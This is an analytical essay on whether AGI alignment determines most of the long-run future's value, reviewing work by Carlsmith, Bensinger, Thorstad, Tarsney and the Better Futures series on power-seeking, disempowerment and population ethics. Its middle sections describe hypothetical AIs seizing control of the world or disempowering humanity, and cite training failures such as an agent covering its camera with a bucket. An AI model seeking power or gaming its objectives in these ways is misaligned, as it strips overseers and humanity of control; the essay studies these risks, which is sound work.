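# Aligned AGI, misaligned AGI and the value of the long-run future: how the argument works

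## What the argument says, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) may come to control most of the matter and energy that civilisation can ever reach. An AGI with the right values would use these resources to create a flourishing future that lasts for a very long time, while one with the wrong values would irreversibly turn them into something of little worth.

Many people who expect very capable AI believe something like this, though they seldom write down every step. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report a common view that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on one challenge, aligning AI. Humanity either fails and permanently loses power, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve its other problems. They trace the view to Beth Barnes and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a future built on slightly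 wrong values would lose almost all its worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view and list other challenges that alignment would not settle, including new weapons, the legal position of digital beings, and a takeover by whichever humans control the AI.

### The terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Other writers define it differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Rob Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, uses the term "STEM-level AGI" for AI that has the mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at a human level. The level of capability matters because a machine that only matches a good chemist would not determine the fate of the accessible universe.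 For that, the argument requires either a great many such machines or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across all domains.

An AI is aligned if it pursues what its intended beneficiaries would want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. The definition is incomplete unless it specifies the beneficiaries, because a system aligned with the directors of one company may be misaligned with everybody else. The claim that misalignment leads to bad results needs a further argument, because it doesn't follow from the definition.

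Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over the future, whether or not they survive. Extinction means that the human species ends, which leaves open whether anything of moral worth comes after it. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

"Potential" is hard to define here. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points to a difficulty with each obvious definition. If potential is the value of the best future still open, then a world under a hostile AI has lost no potential, since the AI could still choose a wonderful future, even though it won't. If potential is the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers had thought would count as an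 existential catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't resolve this, but the rough idea is enough for most purposes.

The last term is the orthogonality thesis, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with any final goal. Bostrom's usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. In Carlsmith's example, an AI programmed to lose at chess gets better at losing when it is made more intelligent, and does not come to think that it ought to win.

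Because the claim is only about what is possible "in principle", intelligence and good values might still go together in most of the systems that people build. Carlsmith, who credits the point to David Chalmers, allows for strong correlations of that kind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls an absolute separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to aid survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is a fair objection to treating an AI's goals as a random draw, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because values that serve an organism's own survival need not include anybody else's welfare. The argument about AGI requires only a modest form of orthogonality, namely that making a system more capable does not automatically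 give it the right values.

### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

- Control: AGI, or whoever directs it, comes to decide the use of most accessible resources, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.
- Fragility: under misaligned values, those resources yield little of value.
- Permanence: nobody can undo this afterwards.
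- Sufficiency: under aligned values, the future is very good.
- Necessity: without AGI, no future that good is reachable.
- Conclusion: whether AGI is aligned settles most of the value of the long-run future.

The pessimistic half of the argument, that misaligned AGI closes off a flourishing future, depends on Control, Fragility and Permanence. Without Control, a misaligned system may do great damage, but other people and systems still shape what comes later. Without Fragility, the AGI uses the accessible resources for its own projects, but those projects may have considerable value. Without Permanence, the rule of misaligned AGI is a bad era that ends, and a flourishing future may still follow. The pessimistic half also requires that a flourishing future was possible in the first place. Sufficiency provides that possibility, as would any route to a great future without AGI.

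The optimistic half of the argument depends on Control and Sufficiency. It also depends on some permanence, because a good beginning doesn't settle the long-run future if the next change of power can undo it.

The conclusion compares a world with aligned AGI to one with misaligned AGI, and that comparison does not depend on whether Necessity is true. Necessity matters to the questions of whether to build AGI at all and how long to wait. If people could reach an equally good future without AGI, then declining to build it would sacrifice nothing in the long run, and building it would risk misalignment for no long-run gain.

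Both halves of the argument must hold, because its conclusion is about the difference in value between a future with aligned AGI and one with misaligned AGI. On a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction without valuable successors is worth 0, the future is worth close to 1 with aligned AGI and close to 0 with misaligned AGI, according to the argument. If the true figures were 0.3 and 0.2, alignment would still be worth having, but it would add only 0.1, and most of the future's possible value would depend on something else.

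The list does not include human extinction. Extinction is one way Control and Fragility could come true, since an AI that wants resources or fears interference might kill everyone. But the conclusion would also hold if an AGI left humanity in comfort on Earth and turned everything beyond it into paperclips. Conversely, humans could die out and leave successors whose lives are well worth living, in which case much of the future's value would remain.

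### Published versions, and where they stop

Carlsmith's version of the argument is probably the most careful one published. It concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, they make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises are true.

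| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
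| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. If a reader now regards the top two rows as certain, the product of the remaining four is about 10%.

The bottom row is the premise about the value of the future, and including it lowers the product only from 5.4% to 5.1%. Carlsmith says of this premise, "I haven't thought about this one very much", and the chapter on it is brief. It mentions that a future under misaligned AI might turn out better than feared if intelligent systems converge on similar objectives, or if the AIs in charge are conscious and happy, or partly aligned. Carlsmith doubts that the "intrinsic rightness" of some objectives would cause such convergence, and does not explore the other possibilities in depth. The report therefore argues in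 detail for something like Control, includes Permanence in its notion of disempowerment, and supports Fragility with only a short discussion. The conclusion above needs a fuller argument for Fragility, as well as the premise Sufficiency, which Carlsmith deliberately leaves aside.

Bensinger's version concludes only that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. "Early" systems are those built within five years of the point at which a developer can see how to make one. Bensinger argues that, as a strong default, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and do not value human survival will want to kill all humans if they can. He also argues that, by default, they will not value human survival, and developers will scale early systems until they are able to kill everyone. In his view, breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination could change these defaults, but very likely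 will not come in time.

Immediately after the conclusion, Bensinger adds that the AGI probably won't create "anything else of significant value" in humanity's place, and treats this as a more important issue than human survival. This claim is Fragility, which is not among the five numbered premises. Someone could accept all five, agree that everyone will die, and still think that the machines would make a worthwhile world.

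AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* makes the value claim one of its premises. It argues that some superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that the outcomes they prefer will probably be "as bad as human extinction", and that such systems will control enough of the future to get those outcomes, or at least to take the future out of human hands. It concludes that the future will be as bad as extinction by default, meaning if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. This comes closest to the pessimistic half, but it measures the loss against human extinction, so the loss to the long-run future depends on how bad extinction would be. AI Impacts calls the argument suggestive but not watertight, and lists as an open question how far an AI's values can differ from ideal ones before the result is catastrophic. Humans' values already differ a good deal, and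 an imperfectly trained AI's values might fall within that range.

An argument of this family can also end at permanent disempowerment. If "capable of disempowering humanity" just means that the AI would succeed if it tried, the final step is nearly a tautology, and the argument depends entirely on whether some AI would try. Even if the reasoning is sound, it contains no premise about value. It would need Fragility as an added premise to show that the future had lost its worth as well as its human rulers.

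These versions all give reasons to worry about misaligned AI, but none supports the optimistic half of the argument. A person can accept all of them and still think that aligned AI would lead to something quite mediocre.

### Aligned, and good

If aligned AGI is defined as AGI that produces good outcomes, then it is true by definition that aligned AGI brings about a good future and that misaligned AGI does not. Both halves of the argument would then hold even if AI were harmless or nobody could ever build it, so they would not help us work out what kind of system leads to a good future.

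Carlsmith avoids this by separating the task of making AI's overall effect on the world good, or at least not catastrophic, from the much narrower task of getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. He defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a fault in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since its objective was the one its designers intended. The definition also applies when the designers have terrible aims. In one of Carlsmith's footnotes, a paperclip maximiser called Bob builds a second one called Fred, and Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximise paperclips.

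Whether an AI is trying to do what certain people want is therefore a separate question from whether its actions are in fact good. A loyal AI serving a despot tries to do what the despot wants, but its actions are not good. The same is true of an AI that faithfully carries out the wishes of decent people who are badly mistaken about what is worth having. An AI with its own purposes might act well without trying to do what those people want, if its purposes happened to include the happiness of others. Because the two questions are separate, Sufficiency and Fragility are claims that could be false. Sufficiency is the claim that competently pursuing what the beneficiaries want leads to very good outcomes. Fragility is the claim that an AI pursuing anything else would achieve little of value.

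A less obvious version of the trap comes from using "misaligned" in both a mild and a strong sense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that some authors count a goal as misaligned whenever it is undesirable from a human point of view. By that standard, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It would be neither surprising nor disastrous if every AI ever built were misaligned in this mild sense. Disaster requires misalignment in a stronger sense, in which the AI cares far too little about humanity being disempowered, or values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that disempowerment. It is easy to establish that misalignment is likely in the mild sense and disastrous in the strong sense, but these two claims together don't show how likely disaster is.

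### The dispute over Control

Thorstad's main target is the usual argument for Control, which relies on instrumental convergence. On this argument, power helps with nearly any final goal, so agents with all sorts of goals will seek it, and sufficiently capable ones will take it from humanity. Thorstad separates three claims of very different strength within this argument. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

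Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is strong enough for the argument, and Thorstad argues that it does not follow from the other claims. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad, who also cares about other people and the rule of law, would rob a bank if there were a chance to get away with it. Agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Bensinger sees the same gap and says that the argument needs "catastrophic" instrumental convergence, not merely the ordinary kind.

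Faults in training might fill the gap. Researchers have collected many examples of AI systems acquiring the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a setting full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue but points out that these systems were very simple and that none failed on anything like the required scale. Language models grasp what people mean. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about motives, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can recognise the answer people approve of, not how a much more capable agent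 would act on a real opportunity. Still, the tomato and key examples do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either, and Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who assert it.

Thorstad finds the formal arguments no more convincing. The best known is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. One state is shutdown, which leads only back to itself, while other moves lead to groups of several states the agent can visit. They then consider every possible way of reassigning the rewards among the states. If one move offers a relabelled copy of everything another move offers, and more, it is best under at least as many reassignments as the other. So for most reward functions, the agent does better to stay switched on.

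Thorstad makes three objections. First, resistance to shutdown helps explain why an AI trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. Second, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless, interconnected states, each one a different way of counting sheep. By the theorem, most agents would enter this "Dreamland" and never leave, so the danger would be easy to remove. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same thing, but then the number of states doesn't matter, which undermines the original result too. The third objection, which seems the most damaging, is that counting possible value functions ignores how learning makes some far more likely than others. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another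 possible set of values, but learning and upbringing made the first set likely and the second very unlikely. Training may do the same for an AI.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney had already defended part of the claim against an earlier paper by Thorstad. He supposes that an agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney makes this definition precise in four ways and proves that, on three of them, such an agent is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one.

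Many pairs of positions, however, can't be ranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which position more agents would prefer depends on what agents tend to want. This problem shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute, because nearly every agent would like to be able to bring about whatever it chooses. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict a good deal about an AI with a real chance of near-total power, but rather little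 about AIs in a world with many other agents, where trying to gain power is risky and uses up resources.

Carlsmith's best reply to the sceptics builds on the same distinction. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes having left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work, and sets out what an agent would weigh before going rogue: how satisfied it is with behaving, how much it wants what it could gain, how much it dislikes the steps required, and how much it fears failure. An employee who could hack the payroll for $10 million, with an even chance of success and a life on the run afterwards, will usually have enough reason to stay honest. An AI that can seize control of the world almost without fail, and by a great many routes, has almost no reason to fear failure. Most scruples about particular acts won't deter it either, because some route will avoid those acts. Its choice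 then depends on whether it prefers controlling the world to its best alternative, and a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to give it that preference.

This at least partly deals with the bank robbery, but not with an agent that objects to the result itself and does not want humanity to lose control by any route. Developers would have to reliably give an AI that objection and have it survive great increases in capability, which is the alignment problem again. Carlsmith also grants that the case depends on one AI having an overwhelming advantage, and thinks people should try to prevent this and may well manage to. It looks harder to avoid a broader condition in which human control lasts only as long as AI systems refrain from seeking power or people succeed in restraining them.

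Control may also come about without any AI seeking power. An obedient AGI hands control to whoever gives the orders, or people may give it up gradually. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation, and they will stop doing so as machines outcompete people in nearly every role. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process under commercial and military pressure, with each firm or army that keeps humans in charge falling behind until nobody can remove the AI without risking collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind these scenarios. *Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the loss, so this path supports Control but counts against Sufficiency.

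Thorstad's paper shows that Control does not follow from the usefulness of power alone. Control could still be true, depending on how far the leading systems pull ahead, how training shapes their motives, and how much power people choose to give them. The following sections assume Control for the sake of argument, because the other premises could fail even if AGI decides everything.

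## Choosing a scale for the value of the future

According to the argument, misaligned AGI would destroy most of the value of the long-run future. "Most" refers to a fraction, and a fraction of value has no meaning until someone chooses which outcome has zero value. Suppose a person rates human extinction at 0, a modest happy civilisation at 5 and the best possible future at 10. The modest civilisation then has half the value of the best future. If the person adds 100 to every rating, the order of the outcomes and the gaps between them stay the same, but the modest civilisation now has 105/110, or about 95%, of the value of the best future. The same is true of Celsius temperatures. 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water only for convenience.

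The usual definitions of existential catastrophe run into this problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, point out that Bostrom's definition, the permanent and drastic loss of potential, treats potential as either present or gone. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, leaving a slight chance of escape, and humanity does escape. The loss was not permanent, but people still had reason to prevent the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. This definition handles the regime well, but it requires a zero point for value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, supplies one by defining the value of humanity's future as the difference in value between that future and immediate, painless extinction, which avoids having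 to identify a true zero.

### Placing futures by gambles

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, turns this into a full scale. Extinction without valuable successors scores 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. To place any other future F on the scale, a person finds the probability p at which F for certain is as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the value of F is also p.

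Suppose someone compares a long, peaceful future in which humanity never leaves Earth with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. They prefer the gamble when it has a 90% chance of the best feasible future, and the peaceful future when that chance is 10%. They find the two equally good at 30%, so the peaceful future is worth 0.3. A 50–50 gamble is worth 0.5, so it is better than a guarantee of the peaceful future. In general, a future is worth less than 0.5 exactly when the 50–50 gamble is better than a guarantee of that future.

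Anyone who holds that a pleasant future would lose most of the achievable value must therefore rank it below a coin toss with extinction on one side. Many people would recoil from that ranking, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own pessimism about ordinary good futures is not intuitively obvious when they put it this way. A person can judge the gamble better and still think that nobody has the right to impose it on eight billion people. The prospect of those people's deaths also affects most people's reaction to the gamble, which makes that reaction a rather unreliable measure of the value of the next billion years.

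The top of the scale depends on the moral view. A person who cares only about pleasant experience and a person who wants most of the cosmos left as wilderness have different best feasible futures, so they assign the 1 to different worlds. The choice also affects what counts as a loss. If a galaxy-spanning civilisation scores 1, much of what most people would count as success starts to look like loss. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, describe a "Techno-Utopian Approach" that dominates the study of existential risk and defines the risk by the loss of very large quantities of value instead of by human extinction.

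A low score can also mislead. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against picturing futures that score 0.00001 as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm removed might score about that much, yet its joy and discovery would be just as real.

### What the scale assumes

Putting every future on a single numerical scale requires the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for expected utility theory. Completeness means that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects never changes which of them is better. These axioms don't presuppose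 consequentialism, since a person can rank every outcome and still refuse to lie or kill to get a better one.

Several serious moral views reject at least one of the axioms. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for a single life of torture rejects continuity, because they consider any gamble with even a tiny chance of torture worse than a dull but safe future. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst possible result just because it is the worst rejects independence. Someone who believes that some futures are too different to compare rejects completeness. MacAskill (2025) calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" in *Better Futures*, the collected series that includes the Moorhouse essay.

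The common view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse also causes problems. Take a world without Ann, a second with Ann at welfare 5, and a third with Ann at welfare 10, with everything else the same. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", both of Ann's worlds are as good as the world without her, and by transitivity they are as good as each other. But the third world is plainly better than the second, because Ann is better off in it. Defenders of the view must either reject transitivity or say that the worlds with Ann cannot be compared with the world without her, which means rejecting completeness. They can still say that some futures are much worse than others, but they can't use the gamble test to give each future a precise score, and a claim like "90% of the value is gone" may have no definite meaning for them.

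### One happy solar system

People who accept the axioms disagree most about scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" that stays within our solar system, where a hundred billion people live at any time, wonderfully happy and free. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth has been restored to a natural paradise, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds.

On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates how many resources are within reach. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so even light that leaves Earth today can never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside that limit, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about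 one 20-billionth of the value it could have achieved. If it used only one star's resources, even perfectly, it would achieve about one part in 10²².

These figures assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord notes is not settled science, and ships that travel close to the speed of light. The volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed, so ships limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Even then, the common-sense utopia would rise only from about 10⁻²² to about 10⁻¹⁹ on the linear scale, which is still almost nothing.

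A linear view therefore has strange consequences for gambles. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth about 10⁻⁵, which is some 10¹⁷ times as much as the common-sense utopia for certain. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, someone who holds the linear view can add a rule against taking such gambles. But rating the gamble so highly already seems wrong to many people.

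This is the main attraction of a bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling and each further unit of resources adds less. Suppose the value of x star systems full of flourishing people is x ÷ (x + 0.25). One star system is then worth 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use to illustrate such a view. Ten are worth about 0.98, and the remaining 10²² or so add only the last 0.02. On this scale the common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future, worth more than 0.5, and nobody should trade it for a 50% chance of the best possible future, let alone a 0.001% chance.

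The same world thus scores 0.8 on one scale and about 10⁻²² on the other, even though the facts about AI and astronomy are the same. If 0.8 is right, a misaligned AI that left humanity the solar system and took everything else would destroy at most a fifth of the future's value, but on the linear view it would destroy practically all of it, unless its own projects were worth something.

### A ceiling on what?

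A bounded view can still give the common-sense utopia about as low a score as the linear view does. The formula measured only what Earth's civilisation does, but the most natural kind of ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may already contain a great deal of value. Suppose that other civilisations have filled the equivalent of 10³⁰ star systems with good lives. Humanity can then raise the total to at most 10³⁰ + 10²². Over such a small range, even a sharply bending curve is almost straight, so one more star system adds about one part in 10²² of what all 10²² would add, just as on the linear view. When extinction again scores 0 and the best feasible future 1, the common-sense utopia drops from 0.8 back to about 10⁻²².

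In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove results of this kind for a range of theories, including average utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone in it. In their illustration, ten billion people have welfare 1. One option raises their welfare to 1.5. The other prevents a catastrophe, so that 10¹⁷ future people live at welfare 2.

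If nobody else exists in the universe, saving the future lifts average welfare from 1 to 2, while the raise lifts it from 1 to 1.5, so saving the future is worth only about twice as much. The astronomical number of future people hardly affects the comparison. But with a background population of 10¹³ at welfare 0, saving the future is worth about 4,000 times as much as the raise. With a background of 10²⁰, it is worth about 40 million times as much, which is nearly the same ratio as adding up everybody's welfare would give.

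The figure of 10¹³ is a rounded-down estimate of the number of mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, heavily discounted for their smaller brains and shorter lives. The figure of 10²⁰ assumes a thousand alien civilisations, each as large as ours might become. How closely a non-linear theory resembles a linear one therefore depends partly on how much life there is elsewhere, which nobody knows.

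To keep the common-sense utopia near the top, a person has to apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what else exists. This has an odd consequence. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. One policy adds 6 in both cases, for a total of 6 or 16. Another adds 17 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 3 if it is worth 10, for a total of 17 or 7. The second policy is surely better for the universe, because it gives an even chance of 7 or 17 instead of 6 or 16. But with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution, adding 17 is hardly better than adding 6, while subtracting 3 is a real loss, so the first policy ranks higher, which violates stochastic dominance.

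A bounded view can also treat bad things in two ways. It can subtract all the bads from all the goods and apply the ceiling to the result, or it can apply a ceiling to the goods and a floor to the bads separately and then add the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second method more natural, and show that it makes a bounded view demanding again. Imagine a civilisation that covers 10²² stars and goes well everywhere except around one, whose resources produce misery. On the formula above, the goods are worth very nearly 1. One star system's worth of bads, treated symmetrically, is worth −0.8. The total is 0.2, far below the 0.8 of the common-sense utopia, so the civilisation would have done better not to expand.

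Netting off avoids this, since 10²² minus two star systems is still about 10²². But it gives an odd result when the good and the bad cancel out. If a million galaxies of misery are exactly offset by galaxies of happiness, the future has the same value as extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises that value to 0.8.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are demanding (they say "fussy"), meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on judging the defects of the undemanding views to be worse than those of the linear view. A reader who finds it absurd to rate a happy solar system at 10⁻²² could reasonably accept the violation of dominance and the sudden leap instead. A pleasant-looking future could also fall short in other ways, such as by mistreating digital minds, and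 some of these would trouble that reader too.

### Who counts

Population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different people in them, affects both the size of the loss and which futures lie above zero. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. The argument's astronomical numbers come from counting all of these lives as lost if humanity goes extinct.

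The total view also implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy ones. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views avoid it by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. On the total view, a trillion people at welfare 2 are better than a hundred billion at welfare 10, by 2 trillion units to 1 trillion. With a critical level of 3, the trillion are worth −1 trillion and the hundred billion are worth +700 billion. The larger population is then worse than extinction, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. An AI that filled space with mildly contented digital minds might therefore produce one of the best futures on the total view and one of the worst on a critical-level view.

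On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the simplest version, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people alive at the time. That is a loss of roughly 10¹⁰ lives rather than 10³². A misaligned AI that killed everyone would still score 0, and one that left today's population in comfort on Earth while it took the remaining galaxies would score close to 1. Misaligned AGI would be terrible for the same reason as any other mass killing, and the fate of the distant stars would not come into it. (The best feasible future might still give people now alive vastly longer lives, which matters to the question of how long to wait for AGI.)

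Many people also accept the Asymmetry (Thomas 2019, *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*), which holds that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. This is quite mild as a claim about duty, but more radical as a claim about value, where it means that a happy new life adds nothing and a wretched one subtracts. If one person in a million is wretched in the common-sense utopia, there are 100,000 wretched people at any time, and no amount of happiness in the other new lives offsets their suffering. Over a long enough future, the total suffering outweighs whatever people now alive gain from survival, so extinction would be better on this view.

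The scale doesn't work if no feasible future is better than extinction, because there is then no positive distance between 0 and 1 to divide up. Greaves acknowledges that her definition assumes premature extinction is enormously bad, and that people who deny this need a different benchmark.

An obvious objection to the Asymmetry is that humanity's survival seems better than its extinction. Knutsson, crediting the philosopher Christopher Meacham, replies that this comparison brings in irrelevant intuitions about the value of species, traditions and knowledge. That seems a fair defence of the Asymmetry, which concerns only the creation of people. It gives less support to the conclusion that extinction would be a small loss, because if traditions and knowledge matter in themselves, extinction would destroy something valuable, and a misaligned AI might too.

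Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that a series of impossibility theorems shows that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of certain sets of very plausible conditions. Waiting for a theory without faults therefore won't resolve these difficulties, and anyone choosing a theory has to choose which intuition to give up.

### Futures worse than extinction

The scale has an upper limit but no lower limit, so a future can score below zero, even far below −1. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that the *Better Futures* series leaves out such futures to keep its argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant. Any comparison between misaligned AI and extinction has to include them.

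The more weight suffering gets, the more easily a future falls below zero. Suppose that every life is either happy by one unit or wretched by one unit, that a share s of lives is wretched, and that suffering counts w times as much as happiness. The future is better than extinction only if 1 − s > w × s, or equivalently s < 1 ÷ (1 + w). With equal weights, the limit on s is 50%. MacAskill guesses, from draft work on moral uncertainty, that bads deserve between four and ten times the weight of goods, which lowers the limit to between 9% and 20%. With a weight of a million, the limit is about one in a million. Under strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, no future is better than extinction.

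On that strict view, the ranking of outcomes is very different from the one the argument assumes. Painless extinction is better than a happy civilisation in which anyone suffers. A misaligned AI that kills everyone and covers the galaxies in mindless machinery is exactly as good as extinction, so it is also better than the happy civilisation. An AI that runs great numbers of minds, some of them in pain, is the worst of all. But even a suffering-focused person has a reason to want humanity to survive if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and cause more suffering than humans would. People can also doubt the value of survival without giving suffering special weight. Greaves mentions the position that humans harm other animals so much that early human extinction would be a net gain on the ordinary total view.

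Someone who is unsure which view is correct can't just average the scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill give three views a one-third chance each of being right. The first is linear in both directions, the second has a ceiling and a floor, and the third has a ceiling but no floor. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on these views, in that order, which averages to 0.53. (The 0.0001 stands in for a very small number.) The worst feasible future scores −1, −1 and −10,000, which averages to −3,334.

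A cautious plan might have a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan might have a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst. The cautious plan scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. On the linear view alone, the ambitious plan would score much higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.05.

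The averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, which is hard to defend. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging this way would have had to cut the linear view's influence over ordinary-sized choices by a factor of a billion, just because that view now had more at stake. If the stakes can differ between views, the views with larger stakes tend to dominate. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, people who maximise expected moral value are led towards the choices favoured by the total and critical-level views, even if they think those views are probably false. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the ambitious plan is much the better of the two on one plausible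 way of putting the three views on a common scale. There is no generally accepted rule for comparing stakes across moral theories, so an appeal to moral uncertainty doesn't settle how much value would be lost to a misaligned AI.

The table ranks three outcomes. In the first, humanity goes extinct painlessly and leaves no successors. In the second, a misaligned AI kills everyone painlessly and expands through space. In the third, people now alive and their descendants form a modest happy civilisation around one star, with a few unhappy lives. The ranking depends heavily on what the AI builds, so the table gives one ranking for an AI whose projects contain no minds and another for an AI whose projects contain vast numbers of minds, one in a thousand of them wretched and the rest happy. The table leaves out aliens and non-human animals, except where a row mentions the rest of the universe.

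| View | AI's projects contain no minds | AI's projects contain mostly happy minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, linear, or with a ceiling on the value of a well-populated universe | Civilisation > extinction = AI | AI > civilisation > extinction |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, bads netted off | Civilisation > extinction = AI | AI > civilisation > extinction, with AI only slightly ahead |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, goods and bads counted separately | Civilisation > extinction = AI | Civilisation > AI, which is about level with extinction |
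| Critical-level view, with the civilisation above the critical level | Civilisation > extinction = AI | AI first if its minds average well above the critical level, last if they average below it |
| Person-affecting view, counting only people now alive | Civilisation > extinction = AI | Civilisation > extinction = AI |
| Happy new lives add nothing, wretched ones subtract | Extinction = AI > civilisation, if the civilisation lasts long enough | Extinction > civilisation > AI, if the civilisation lasts long enough |
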